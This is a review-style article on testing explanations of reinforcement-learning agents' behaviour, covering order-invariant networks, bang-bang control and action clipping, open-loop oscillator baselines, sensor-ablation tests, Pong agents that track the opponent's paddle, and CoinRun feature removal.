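In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) ran a reordering test on Atari agents that receive a list of objects instead of pixels. Fully connected agents lost 85–93% of their performance when the list was shuffled. If the ball is always in the same slot, the slot is a good way to identify it, so this dependence was not necessarily a fault in training. Shuffling the list did not affect an agent with a transformer, a type of network that can process its inputs as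 an unordered set. But that agent lost 50% of its performance when the whole scene shifted on the screen, so passing the reordering test is weak evidence that an agent can handle other symmetries.

A policy can also pass for a bad reason. A robot that drives north whatever it observes satisfies f(Px) = f(x). Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, found a real case in teams of simulated agents that had to spread out over several landmarks. Each agent gets its own action, so reordering the agents should not change which action each one gets. In teams of three, random reordering changed 50% of the chosen actions. Adding a training penalty for order dependence reduced this to 11%, but the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action rose from 19% to 88%.

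With four agents and a penalty a fifth as strong, no actions changed in the reordering test, because all four agents made the same move at every step. That team also had the highest return of the six that Thakur and Singhal compared, although they trained each with only one seed. Neither the return nor the reordering test would have exposed the problem, so Thakur and Singhal recommend reporting both with a measure of how varied the actions are. For the target-seeking robot, it also helps to move a target and check that the command changes.

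### Untrained networks as a control

If initial weights choose the slot, the preference should be partly visible before training. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* shows how structured the behaviour of an untrained network can be. In a toy environment, networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the same size as the robot's, moved an agent along nearly straight paths. The reason is that a smooth network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. After one small step the observation has hardly changed, so the next action is almost the same. For simple dynamics, the paper proves that

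distance from a straight path after t steps ≤ ½ · δ · A · L · t²

where δ is the longest possible step, A is how strongly the action affects the next position, and L is how fast the network's output can change as the agent moves. With δ = 0.1, A = 1 and L = 0.05, an agent that has travelled about 1 unit in ten steps is at most 0.25 units off the line. A robot that drives straight at a target may look as if it has made up its mind, but driving straight is what this architecture tends to do anyway.

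The toy environment has no targets, so it cannot show a slot preference. The right control is the robot's own network with many different sets of random weights. This takes little compute even at a large scale. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) ran 10,000 random networks for each of three small architectures, with 20 episodes per network. For the robot, one could measure how strongly each slot affects the command in an untrained network, then train the network and see whether it prefers the slot that had the strongest effect. If random weights are the only cause of the preference, each slot should be preferred about a third of the time over many seeds. The third slot might be preferred less often, since half of the training episodes have only two targets and may leave it empty.

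### Networks that ignore order by design

A more thorough remedy is a network whose output cannot depend on the order in which the targets are listed. The simplest design applies the same small network h to every target, adds the results and computes the command from the sum. Since h(a) + h(b) = h(b) + h(a), reordering the targets does not change the command, whatever the weights are.

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built a more flexible version in which an attention mechanism gives each input its own weight in the sum. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, shuffling the five inputs cut an ordinary network's average score from 593 to 38, while the order-invariant network scored 472 before and 471 after. On a four-legged walking task, shuffling cut the ordinary network's score from 2700 to 232, while the order-invariant network scored 2576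 with shuffled inputs.

The invariant networks scored somewhat lower on unshuffled inputs because each input was a single unlabelled number, and the network needed time to identify which was the pole's angle and which was the cart's speed. Reshuffling the inputs during an episode forced it to start again, and reshuffling every 25 steps reduced the pole-balancing score to 107. The robot's network should not have this difficulty, since each slot already contains a complete description of its target.

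Order invariance would not make the robot choose evenly between equidistant targets. A network can ignore the order of the list and still always turn left. Suppose that mirroring the scene also mirrors the network's command. In a perfectly symmetric two-target layout, mirroring only swaps the targets, which the network ignores, so the command must equal its own mirror image. It therefore has no sideways component, and the robot drives straight between the targets until noise pushes it off the line.

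## Simulated walkers: extreme actions and controllers without sensors

The target-seeking robot preferred one slot because of its network's weights, not because of anything in the scene. Learned controllers for simulated walking robots often drive a joint with full force in one direction, then the other, and rarely use anything in between. The cause of this habit, which engineers call bang-bang control, is harder to trace. Someone watching might think a full-force push is the robot catching itself before it falls, or assume that a robot that walks well must be using its sensors to keep its balance. Either explanation can be right, but watching the robot walk is not enough to establish it.

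### When full force is the best choice

Suppose an action a, between −1 and 1, sets the force of a motor, and each unit of force changes the future return by k. If the reward does not penalise effort, the agent should maximise k · a by choosing 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. A k of 0.01 leads to the same full force as a k of 10, so the size of a push does not show how much the push matters.

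Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, work out when this simple case applies. The action has to affect the robot's motion linearly, as a motor's torque does, and the reward has to depend only on the robot's state. The value of k then changes from moment to moment as the robot moves. A cost for effort changes the best action:

| Cost of effort | Best action |
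|---|---|
| None | Full force, in the direction given by the sign of k |
| Absolute value of a | 0 if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise full force |
| a² | k/2, or full force if k/2 is beyond a limit |

With a squared cost, a k of 0.01 leads to a force of 0.005, so a gentle push and a hard one now indicate different values of k.

If effort is not penalised and k is 0, the argument gives no reason to prefer any action. This happens in tasks such as balancing, where the right force is often small. A controller that can only use full force then has to alternate rapidly between the two limits. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives the example of a quadrotor flying along the centreline of a narrow gate while switching between maximum and minimum thrust. The paper's remedy is to add the midpoint to the controller's options.

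### Policies with only two actions

In most algorithms for continuous control, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian for each motor, from which the agent draws its action. Seyde and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with an output that allows only the minimum or maximum action in PPO, SAC, MPO (which learns from stored experience) and DreamerV2 (which learns a model of the environment from images). They tested the change on eight tasks from a standard simulated suite: two versions of swinging up a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a walking dog, a finger that spins an object, a walking humanoid, a running quadruped and a two-legged walker.

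The learning curves, from four seeds each, show that the two-valued policies generally earned about as much reward as the Gaussian ones. The exceptions were SAC, which did worse with two values on the cart tasks, and DreamerV2, which did badly on the finger task. On the cart task with an effort penalty, the two-valued controller balanced the pole but kept being penalized for force that it had no way to reduce.

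These results show that full force is enough for most of the tasks, but they don't show whether ordinary policies use it. Seyde and colleagues therefore counted the actions of trained Gaussian policies over 1,000 steps. On the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, most actions were near a limit. On the cart task with an effort cost, the policy used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there. They also trained two-valued policies to imitate Gaussian ones, which removes differences in exploration. These imitators did about as well as Gaussian imitators on every task except the humanoid. How often the humanoid used full force varied between joints and between seeds.

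Adding an effort penalty to the walker and quadruped tasks made the Gaussian policies' actions smaller and smoother, although the quadruped lost some of its original return. On tasks where reward was rare, Gaussian agents learned to save effort by hardly moving, so they never found the reward and ended with returns of 0. Two-valued agents solved the same tasks because they could not save effort. Anyone who adds an effort penalty to test an explanation should first check that the retrained agent still performs the task.

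### How clipping produces extreme actions

Many programs sample actions from a Gaussian, which is unbounded, and clip each one to the motor's permitted range. If the mean is 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.6 and the range is [−1, 1], about 37% of samples exceed 1 and are clipped to full force. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 lowers the share to 2%. But if the mean is 1.5, almost every action is at the limit even with a standard deviation of 0.1. The recorded actions can therefore look much the same whether the cause is random exploration or a mean outside the range.

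The action limits that a programmer declares can have the same effect. The slides *Which algorithm is better?* warn about a range of only −0.02 to 0.02. With that range, an untrained policy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would take an action at one of the limits 98% of the time.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, separated the two causes for a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles, which they trained with PPO to follow a recorded human walk. The policy put 89% of its muscle commands within 5% of a limit, and 82% of its means lay outside the permitted range. They then recalculated the share of commands near a limit on the states the policy had visited. It was still 84% with the standard deviation set to zero, and 78% with the means moved to the middle of the range and the standard deviation unchanged. Either cause alone was therefore enough to push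 most commands close to a limit.

The obvious physical explanation was wrong. Real muscles respond with a delay, and a controller might use extreme commands to overcome it. But when He and colleagues removed the simulated delay, 87% of commands were still near a limit. Changing the output distribution had a much larger effect:

| Output | Commands near a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped Gaussian | 89% | 12,389 |
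| Beta distribution | 15% | 13,698 |
| Squashed Gaussian, usual entropy bonus | 71% | 13,829 |
| Squashed Gaussian, no entropy bonus | 30% | 16,011 |
| Squashed Gaussian, entropy of the executed action | 19% | 15,539 |

A Beta distribution covers only the permitted range, so it needs no clipping. The squashed Gaussians use a smooth function, tanh, to squeeze any number into the range. The entropy bonus is a small reward for randomness that keeps the agent exploring, and for a Gaussian the entropy is

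sum over motors of log(standard deviation) + constant

The mean does not appear in this formula, so the bonus pushes the standard deviation up but does nothing to keep the mean in range. If entropy is computed after squashing instead, actions that pile up at a limit count as less random, and the bonus pulls the means inwards.

He and colleagues found the same order on a task in which a simulated dog has to stand. With the usual bonus, 46% of actions were near a limit, compared with 24% with no bonus and 5% with the corrected one. A simple penalty on the mean worked as well. They tested only PPO, in simulation, with three seeds per condition.

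The argument for full force probably doesn't apply to the muscle task, even though that task has no effort penalty either, because its reward depends on following a recorded movement. Once a leg is on the target path, more force in either direction moves it off, so k is near 0 and full force has no advantage.

The network's mean output can also be a poor guide to the behaviour. With the usual bonus and squashing, the muscle policy scored 13,829 when it sampled its actions but only 899 when it always used the mean. An explanation based on the mean actions would therefore describe a walker that barely works.

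### What an extreme action shows

A single full-force push shows at most which direction the policy favoured at that moment, and not even that if sampling noise produced the push. Inferring urgency requires evidence that the policy uses less force when less is at stake. The easiest first step is to read the mean and standard deviation before clipping. Two kinds of retraining can then separate the possible causes. One changes the output distribution and keeps the task the same. If the extreme actions disappear and the return does not fall, the task did not require them. The other keeps the output distribution and adds a penalty on large actions to the task. If the extreme actions disappear, the policy was probably using full force because nothing penalized it. Both comparisons need several seeds.

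Extreme actions are still common in recent systems. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports that its drone-racing policies often ran the motors either fully on or fully off until training included a penalty for changes in the mean action. Such bang-bang control may well be close to optimal in a race, where only time counts, but it wears out hardware. Smoother control does not always lower the return. In a comparison in *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026), one smoothing method cut a measure of jerkiness from 0.10 to 0.01 for SAC, while the average reward rose from 881 to 964. For TD3, a related algorithm, jerkiness fell from 0.36 to 0.04 and reward from 802 to 757. Rewards varied so much between trials that neither change in reward is strong evidence of an effect.

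### Walking without looking

An open-loop controller carries out a plan without checking the results. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built one for five standard simulated robots. Each joint follows a wave:

target angle = A · sin(θ + φ) + B

A is the size of the swing, B is its centre, and φ is the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, which lets a leg swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. An optimiser tries sets of parameters and keeps those that earn high returns. The two-jointed Swimmer needs only three parameters, and on average the oscillators had 800 times fewer parameters than PPO's networks and 27,000 times fewer than SAC's.

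Raffin and colleagues trained each method ten times. DDPG is an older algorithm related to SAC, and ARS searches at random for a good linear policy. The learning algorithms trained for one million steps, and the last column shows the oscillators' results with three times their normal budget.

| Robot | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
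| Ant | 4514 | 796 | 265 | 1241 | 1235 | 2130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10538 | 1770 | 11267 | 2195 | 2400 | 4003 |
| Hopper | 4039 | 1817 | 1240 | 2538 | 1241 | 2056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3192 | 1817 | 563 | 444 | 1508 | 2500 |

PPO's scores for Hopper and Walker2d are identical down to the standard error, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. The oscillators beat every learning algorithm on Swimmer. They also beat PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, but SAC scored about four times as high as the oscillators on those two robots at the normal budget. The Ant score is also less impressive than it looks because the standard reward includes a point for every step on which the robot stays upright. An ant that stands still for a full episode of 1,000 steps therefore scores about 1,000.

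The system as a whole is not quite blind. The simulated robots need torques, not target angles, so a simple controller converts one into the other:

torque = P · (target angle − actual angle) − D · (joint speed)

This formula reads each joint's angle and speed. Raffin and colleagues treat it as part of the environment because many real robots have such a controller built in, but it gives the oscillators some feedback at the joints. The oscillators have no information about the robot's balance, height or direction of travel.

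The advantage reversed on hardware. Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators on a simulation of a cat-sized robot with springs in its legs, then ran both on the real robot without further training. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators reached 0.55. On the real robot, the oscillators reached 0.36 but SAC reached only 0.04, because it sent rapidly changing commands that the motors could not follow well. They deliberately trained without the random variations that engineers use to prepare a policy for hardware, so this is not the best that SAC could do.

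Oscillators fail when the robot has to react. Random pushes lowered their scores, and they cannot get up after a fall or steer towards a goal. Later work tends to combine them with learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (2026), an oscillator supplies the basic step and a learned policy adds corrections for balance and steering. For such a robot, setting the corrections to zero shows how much of the walking comes from the oscillator.

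The oscillators are most useful for interpretation as a reference policy. A score of 2,400 on HalfCheetah is no evidence that a policy uses sensors to keep its balance. A score of 10,500 is stronger evidence, but the oscillators can produce only simple waves, and a more elaborate fixed sequence of actions might score higher. Even a high score is therefore not proof, and a claim that a policy uses its sensors has to be tested separately.

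### Testing whether a policy uses its sensors

One test of whether a policy relies on its sensors is to record its actions and replay them with the sensors disconnected. The replay has to start from a different state or include different disturbances. In a simulator without randomness, replaying the actions from the same start reproduces the episode even if the policy reacted to its sensors at every step, because the recorded actions already include those reactions.

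Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, used this test in a wind tunnel. Their policy moved two flaps at the back of a model vehicle and reduced its drag by 3.6%. When they replayed the same flap movements from another random state of the airflow, most of the benefit disappeared, so the live policy depended on feedback. A standard SAC agent in the same tunnel had learned to hold the flaps almost still, which also reduced drag, but by less.

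Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, got the opposite result with a cylinder that an agent rotates in flowing water. A policy trained to increase drag raised it by 25.5% live and 23.2% in replay, so the replay kept 91% of the effect. A policy trained to reduce drag lowered it by 32.4% live and 32.1% in replay. They let the water settle before each run, which made the starting conditions similar. A successful replay shows that a fixed sequence of actions can achieve nearly the same average result, but, as they point out, it does not rule out a role for feedback in the live policy.

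Whether a fixed action sequence is enough can also vary within one task. In *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a replay moved a droplet along the straight part of an L-shaped path but stopped at the corner. On a small humanoid robot in *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026), playing back a fixed walk succeeded in 62% of office trials, and a conventional feedback controller raised this to 78%. The general condition for a fixed sequence to be enough, according to *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that disturbances are small and small errors do not grow.

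A second test leaves the policy in control but changes what it observes. The researcher freezes a sensor's reading, or replaces it with readings from another episode, and measures how much the actions and the return change. Recorded readings are usually better than zeros or large constants, which may be unlike anything in training. If nothing changes, the policy may still be getting the same information from another sensor.

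This test shows what a policy uses, which may be more than it needs. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor, SAC's performance fell quickly. SAC agents trained with that noise coped much better, and the oscillators never had the sensor. The original agents depended on a reading that was not essential for walking. The same caution applies to *SENSE-STEP* (2026), where a soft four-legged robot slowed after noise replaced its motion and ground-force signals. The noise may have misled a policy that could have learned to walk without those signals. The paper's other comparison, in which the robot walked 41% faster with feedback than with an open-loop gait, is better evidence that feedback helps.

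The third test, training again without the sensor, shows whether the information is necessary for learning. Its result can differ from those of the other two tests. When Terpin and D'Andrea withheld measurements of the water's flow during training, agents still learned to reduce drag by 31.4%, but none of the ten runs trained to increase drag learned to do so. Yet replaying the recorded actions of a successful drag-increasing policy worked without any sensors, so the agent needed the flow measurements to discover the movement but not to carry it out. The measurements may have been needed for learning partly because drag usually fell at first, even in runs that later increased it, so early attempts appeared to fail.

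Retraining can also check a saliency ranking. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, ranked nine types of sensor reading on a simulated four-legged robot. Joint angles, body orientation and the body's linear and angular velocity ranked highest. Policies trained on only the top-ranked readings for each skill achieved 94% to 99% of the score of policies trained on all nine. Policies trained on only the five low-ranked types moved forward at 12% of the full policy's speed when trotting and 6% when bounding.

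The trotting and bounding policies also received input from a clock, which is not a sensor but marks the current point in the stride. Yu and colleagues left it out of their main ranking because they were interested in feedback. When they included it, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any type of sensor reading. Without it, the robot did not learn a regular gait. A sensor test on such a policy should stop the clock in a separate trial, because much of the rhythm that looks like a response to the ground may come from the clock.

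## Pong agents that track the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the other misses, and the first to reach 21 points wins, so the final score, measured as the agent's points minus the opponent's, lies between −21 and 21. Trained agents often score 16 or higher, which means that they rarely miss. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that such agents relied on the opponent's paddle, although their high scores would suggest that they follow the ball.

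The opponent is a simple script. It moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, with a small delay, so its paddle reveals the ball's height. To measure how closely, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is 45 pixels, and an estimate based on the opponent's paddle has a typical error of

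45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so this is accurate enough to return most balls. The correlation is probably somewhat lower when a trained agent plays, since it wins points with shots the opponent fails to reach. But the opponent's paddle is easier to see reliably than the ball, which flickers on the screen.

### A decision tree that exposed the shortcut

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. Their agents have two concept bottlenecks, which are stages that pass on only quantities people understand. The first lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour, and the second computes relations between objects, such as vertical distance. PPO trains a small network to choose actions from these quantities, and a decision tree then learns to imitate the network.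 In these experiments the object list came from the game's memory, so the agents did not have to recognise objects in images.

In Pong, the decision tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the tree's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary PPO agents that learn from the screen image had averaged 16.4 with the opponent visible, and they fell to the same level. Several DQN agents did about as badly. The results for the image-based agents matter more because their input did not include the opponent's position as a number.

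Agents can play well without the shortcut. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the object list, along with a few irrelevant properties such as colour, and trained again, the new trees scored 17.5 on ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before. They could also play when the opponent was invisible. Agents that earned an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball did not rely on the opponent either. At least two strategies therefore earn nearly the same return under the usual training, so the score does not favour the one people expect.

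### Why the saliency maps looked right

Saliency maps of the image-based agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. One would expect this whether an agent follows the ball and aims its shots past the opponent or uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball.

Two made-up controllers show why the maps could not separate these strategies. Each moves its paddle until its command is zero:

Follower: command = 0.9 · (opponent − own) + 0.1 · (ball − own)
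Aimer: command = 1.0 · (ball − own) − 0.1 · (opponent − own)

Here "own", "opponent" and "ball" are heights in pixels. The follower mostly tracks the opponent. The aimer tracks the ball but shifts slightly depending on the opponent's position, to hit the ball off-centre. All three objects affect both commands, so a method that highlights whatever affects the output will highlight all three for both controllers.

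If the ball and the opponent are both at height 60, both controllers settle at 60. If the ball is at 60 but the opponent is stuck at 100, the follower settles at 96 and misses the ball. The aimer settles at about 56 and still hits it, since its paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. We can tell the two controllers apart only in a situation like this, which ordinary play almost never produces.

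A saliency map that showed the opponent as brighter than the ball might raise suspicion that the agent tracks the opponent instead of the ball. It would not prove this, because an agent could also have good tactical reasons to respond strongly to the opponent. The map shows where the relevant information is, but not what the network does with it.

### Freezing the opponent

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of altered Atari games, including the situation in which the two controllers differ. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's working memory while a game runs, which requires knowing what each memory cell does. In Pong, for example, two cells hold the opponent's height. If one is changed, the game immediately restores it, but changing the other moves the opponent's paddle.

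In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent and moves normally again once the agent has hit it. The program freezes the opponent by repeatedly writing its old height back into memory. The opponent's height therefore stops matching the ball's during the part of the rally when the agent needs to know where the ball is. The scoring, the colours, the ball's motion and the agent's controls stay the same. Every object also remains visible, which makes this a cleaner intervention than hiding the opponent.

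An agent might fail at this version because the version is hard to learn. To check, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the variations themselves, with three seeds and 10 million frames each:

| Variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation | Random play on variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
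| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2312 | 456 | 2228 | 135 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3480 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column of scores shows that the same algorithm, when trained against the lazy enemy, does slightly better there than it does on the original Pong. The difficulty of the task therefore doesn't explain the drop to −12.6, which is due to what the agents learned in ordinary Pong. The comparison doesn't test agents trained against the lazy enemy on the original game. If they had learned to follow the ball, they should play both versions well.

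PPO scored nothing on the variations in the last two rows, even when it trained on them, so they are not easy games for this algorithm, although people find them easier than the originals.

### Simpler games as a control

Earlier researchers found that DQN agents did badly on harder versions of Atari games. This result is ambiguous, because a sound strategy can also fail when a game becomes harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore argued in 2025 for testing agents on simplified games. If the new version is at least as easy as the old one, extra difficulty cannot explain a lower score.

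Blüml and colleagues tested DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the agent in parallel. The agents had trained only on the original games. They were tested on 32 variations of 17 games, although C51 agents were available for only 12 games. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version. For each version, the researchers discarded the best and worst quarters of the scores and averaged the rest.

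To measure the change, they subtracted the score of random play in each version:

change = [(altered − random in altered) − (original − random in original)] / |original − random in original|

In Asterix, for example, PPO scored 8,588 in the original and 5,594 in a variation with a different character. Random play scored 219 in the original and 2,063 in the variation. After subtracting these random-play scores, PPO's loss is 58%, compared with 35% from the raw scores. A corrected change of −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the variation.

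The Pong results show how much the algorithms differed:

| Player | Original Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human participants | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

PPO's corrected loss is 85%, and IMPALA's is 10%, which is small enough to be chance. So the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Two PPO agents that saw the objects with the background masked out also coped fairly well, scoring 12 against the lazy enemy, compared with 18 and 19 in the original game. We do not know why IMPALA's loss was so small. Blüml and colleagues mention its training method and its network as possible reasons, but their paper gives conflicting descriptions of PPO's network, so comparing the two agents cannot separate these explanations.

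IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, and the other image-based algorithms generally lost more. But performance sometimes improved. In the Asterix variation, IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218, far more than the increase in the random-play score could explain.

Agents that receive a list of objects were hardly affected by changes of colour, but most still did much worse when the gameplay changed. The concept-bottleneck agents with decision trees held up best, losing less than 30% of their original score on 9 of the 15 games. Because this measure is relative, an agent can do well on it while playing poorly in both versions. A list of objects does not prevent shortcuts, since researchers found the Pong problem in an agent of this type. Its main advantage is that a person can find the shortcut by reading the tree and remove it by editing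 the list.

### The human comparison

Whether a variation is simpler is partly a matter of opinion, so Blüml and colleagues also tested people. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, 128 remained after exclusions, although the paper also gives the number as 134. This leaves eight or nine people per game.

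Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player but gives a larger reward for each robbery. They fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze changed. Corrected for random play, human scores there dropped by about 37% and PPO's by 98%. These two variations are therefore not simplifications in the intended sense, and the agents' failures on them are weaker evidence of shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness or strategies tied to the old maze could explain the human decline in Ms. Pac-Man, but say this needs further study.

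The 13 improvements are also less certain than they appear. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and the variation overlap in seven of them, including Pong, where the human averages were −15.2 and −12.2. Comparing each person's two scores might be more precise, since the same people played both versions. But everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, so some of the improvement could be due to learning. A group that played the original in both sessions would show how much scores improve with practice alone.

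People also had information that the agents lacked. The paper's example instruction page told Freeway players, who guide a chicken across a road, that all the cars had stopped. An agent has to discover this from the screen.

The human study shows that most of the altered games remain playable without retraining and that people usually do not get worse at them. It does not show that people play them better than the agents. Against the lazy enemy, PPO's score of −15 after its collapse was within the confidence interval for the human average, and IMPALA's score of 6 was far above it. People stayed about as good as they were, while the agents lost most of a large lead.

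### What else could lower the score

Even when the altered game is easier, the agent may fail simply because the screen looks different from anything in its training. Some results in the same study make this a serious possibility. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. Moving the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. These networks are very sensitive to details of the image, since their scores fell even though neither change removed a cue that an observer would call a clever shortcut.

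Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games as new programs that behave much like the originals. They note that small differences in implementation prevent trained agents from transferring directly between independent simulators. If an agent can fail in a careful copy of its own game, its failure in an altered game does not by itself show which cue it was using.

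For Pong, the evidence is more specific than a fall in score. The decision tree explicitly compared the two paddles, and removing the opponent from its inputs fixed the problem. The lazy enemy introduces no new colours or shapes, but it creates new arrangements, such as a ball near the top of the screen approaching the agent while the opponent stands near the bottom. An image-based network might respond badly to these arrangements even if it never used the opponent as a stand-in for the ball.

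A direct test would record where the agent's paddle goes. If the agent follows the opponent, its paddle should settle near the height where the opponent froze, as the follower's does in the example above. If the frozen opponent merely disrupts the network, the misses should have no consistent relation to that height. Another useful control would be to freeze or move something equally visible that carries no information about the ball. A large drop in performance would then suggest general fragility.

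The same objection is stronger for games in which the edit removes the agent's source of reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues report in *HackAtari* that fighting the monkeys earns about 4.5 times as many points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. In the 2025 study, removing the monkeys reduces PPO's score from 13,525 to 0. This shows that the agent did not learn the goal described in the manual, whereas a person who has read the manual knows to climb even without the monkeys. But the agent had learned what the reward favoured, so the fault lies in the reward and not in a misleading cue.

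That difference in prior knowledge limits the comparison. Adults know that a ball keeps moving on its own and that the point of Pong is to hit it. A network that starts from random weights learns only from the training games, in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height while the ball approaches, so it has little reason to prefer the ball. CoinRun agents face a similar ambiguity between a coin and the place where it usually appears. The human results show that the strategy people use carries over to the new game, but not that an ideal learner with only the agent's experience would have found that strategy.

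Blüml and colleagues largely accept this point about prior knowledge and argue that designers should build more human assumptions into agents. They respond to the worry about adaptation mainly by using simplified games. This addresses difficulty, but unfamiliar input remains an alternative explanation. They also acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes it hard to compare performance losses across games, and that future agents could overfit to the published variations.

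### Later results

*JAXtari* repeated the general experiment in October 2026 with PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games. The agents again usually did worse in altered versions, and improvements were rare. The rebuilt games allow a wider range of edits, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whereas most of the memory edits could only switch something off.

Derstroff and colleagues trained transformer agents on lists of objects from 13 Atari games and tested them on the HackAtari variations. Agents that received each object's position on the screen lost 30% of their performance, while agents that received positions relative to their own character lost 4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because Derstroff and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score instead of the score of random play. An agent that receives relative positions could still learn the Pong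 shortcut, since the list includes the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle.

Both follow-ups share authors with the HackAtari papers, so neither is an independent replication. Each of these agents learned a single game from scratch, so the results do not apply directly to the general-purpose models of 2026, which have learned from a wide range of other material and may, like the human participants, already know what a ball is for.

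The missing controls are now much faster to run. On *JAXtari*, a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of screen images in under an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers could train agents on ordinary Pong, on the lazy enemy version and on a mixture of the two, using several random seeds for each, then test every agent on both versions and record where its paddle goes.

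## CoinRun and maze agents: the object or its usual place

Pong agents can use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball because the two are nearly always level. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level are linked in a similar way. A character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies, saws and lava to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents cope with new levels, so a program generates each layout from a seed. The layout varies, but the coin is always at the end, so an agent that has learned to get the coin earns the same reward as one that has learned to run to the end.

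### What a CoinRun network detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on CoinRun with PPO. After about 2 billion steps, it failed roughly 1 level in 200. The network takes a single image and outputs action probabilities and a state-value. Since the coin is the only reward, the value estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

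To find out what the value depends on, they examined the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, which are grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern at every position in the image. They used a method called integrated gradients, which raises all the activations (the numbers in the grids) from zero to their actual levels and tracks the effect on the value V:

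attribution of activation a = a × (average of ∂V/∂a along the way)

The attributions add up to the total change in V. For example, if V rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a coin channel might account for +0.5 and a saw channel for −0.1.

Hilton and colleagues calculated attributions for a few thousand images and used a statistical method to reduce the channels to a few features. They named each feature after the image patches that activated it most. The main features responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and anything moving right. Coins usually raised the value and enemies lowered it. The same calculation works for action probabilities, but most of their examples concern the value.

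They tested the hazard features by editing the network. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to saws, the edit removes that direction from the activations a before the next layer receives them:

a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
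|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
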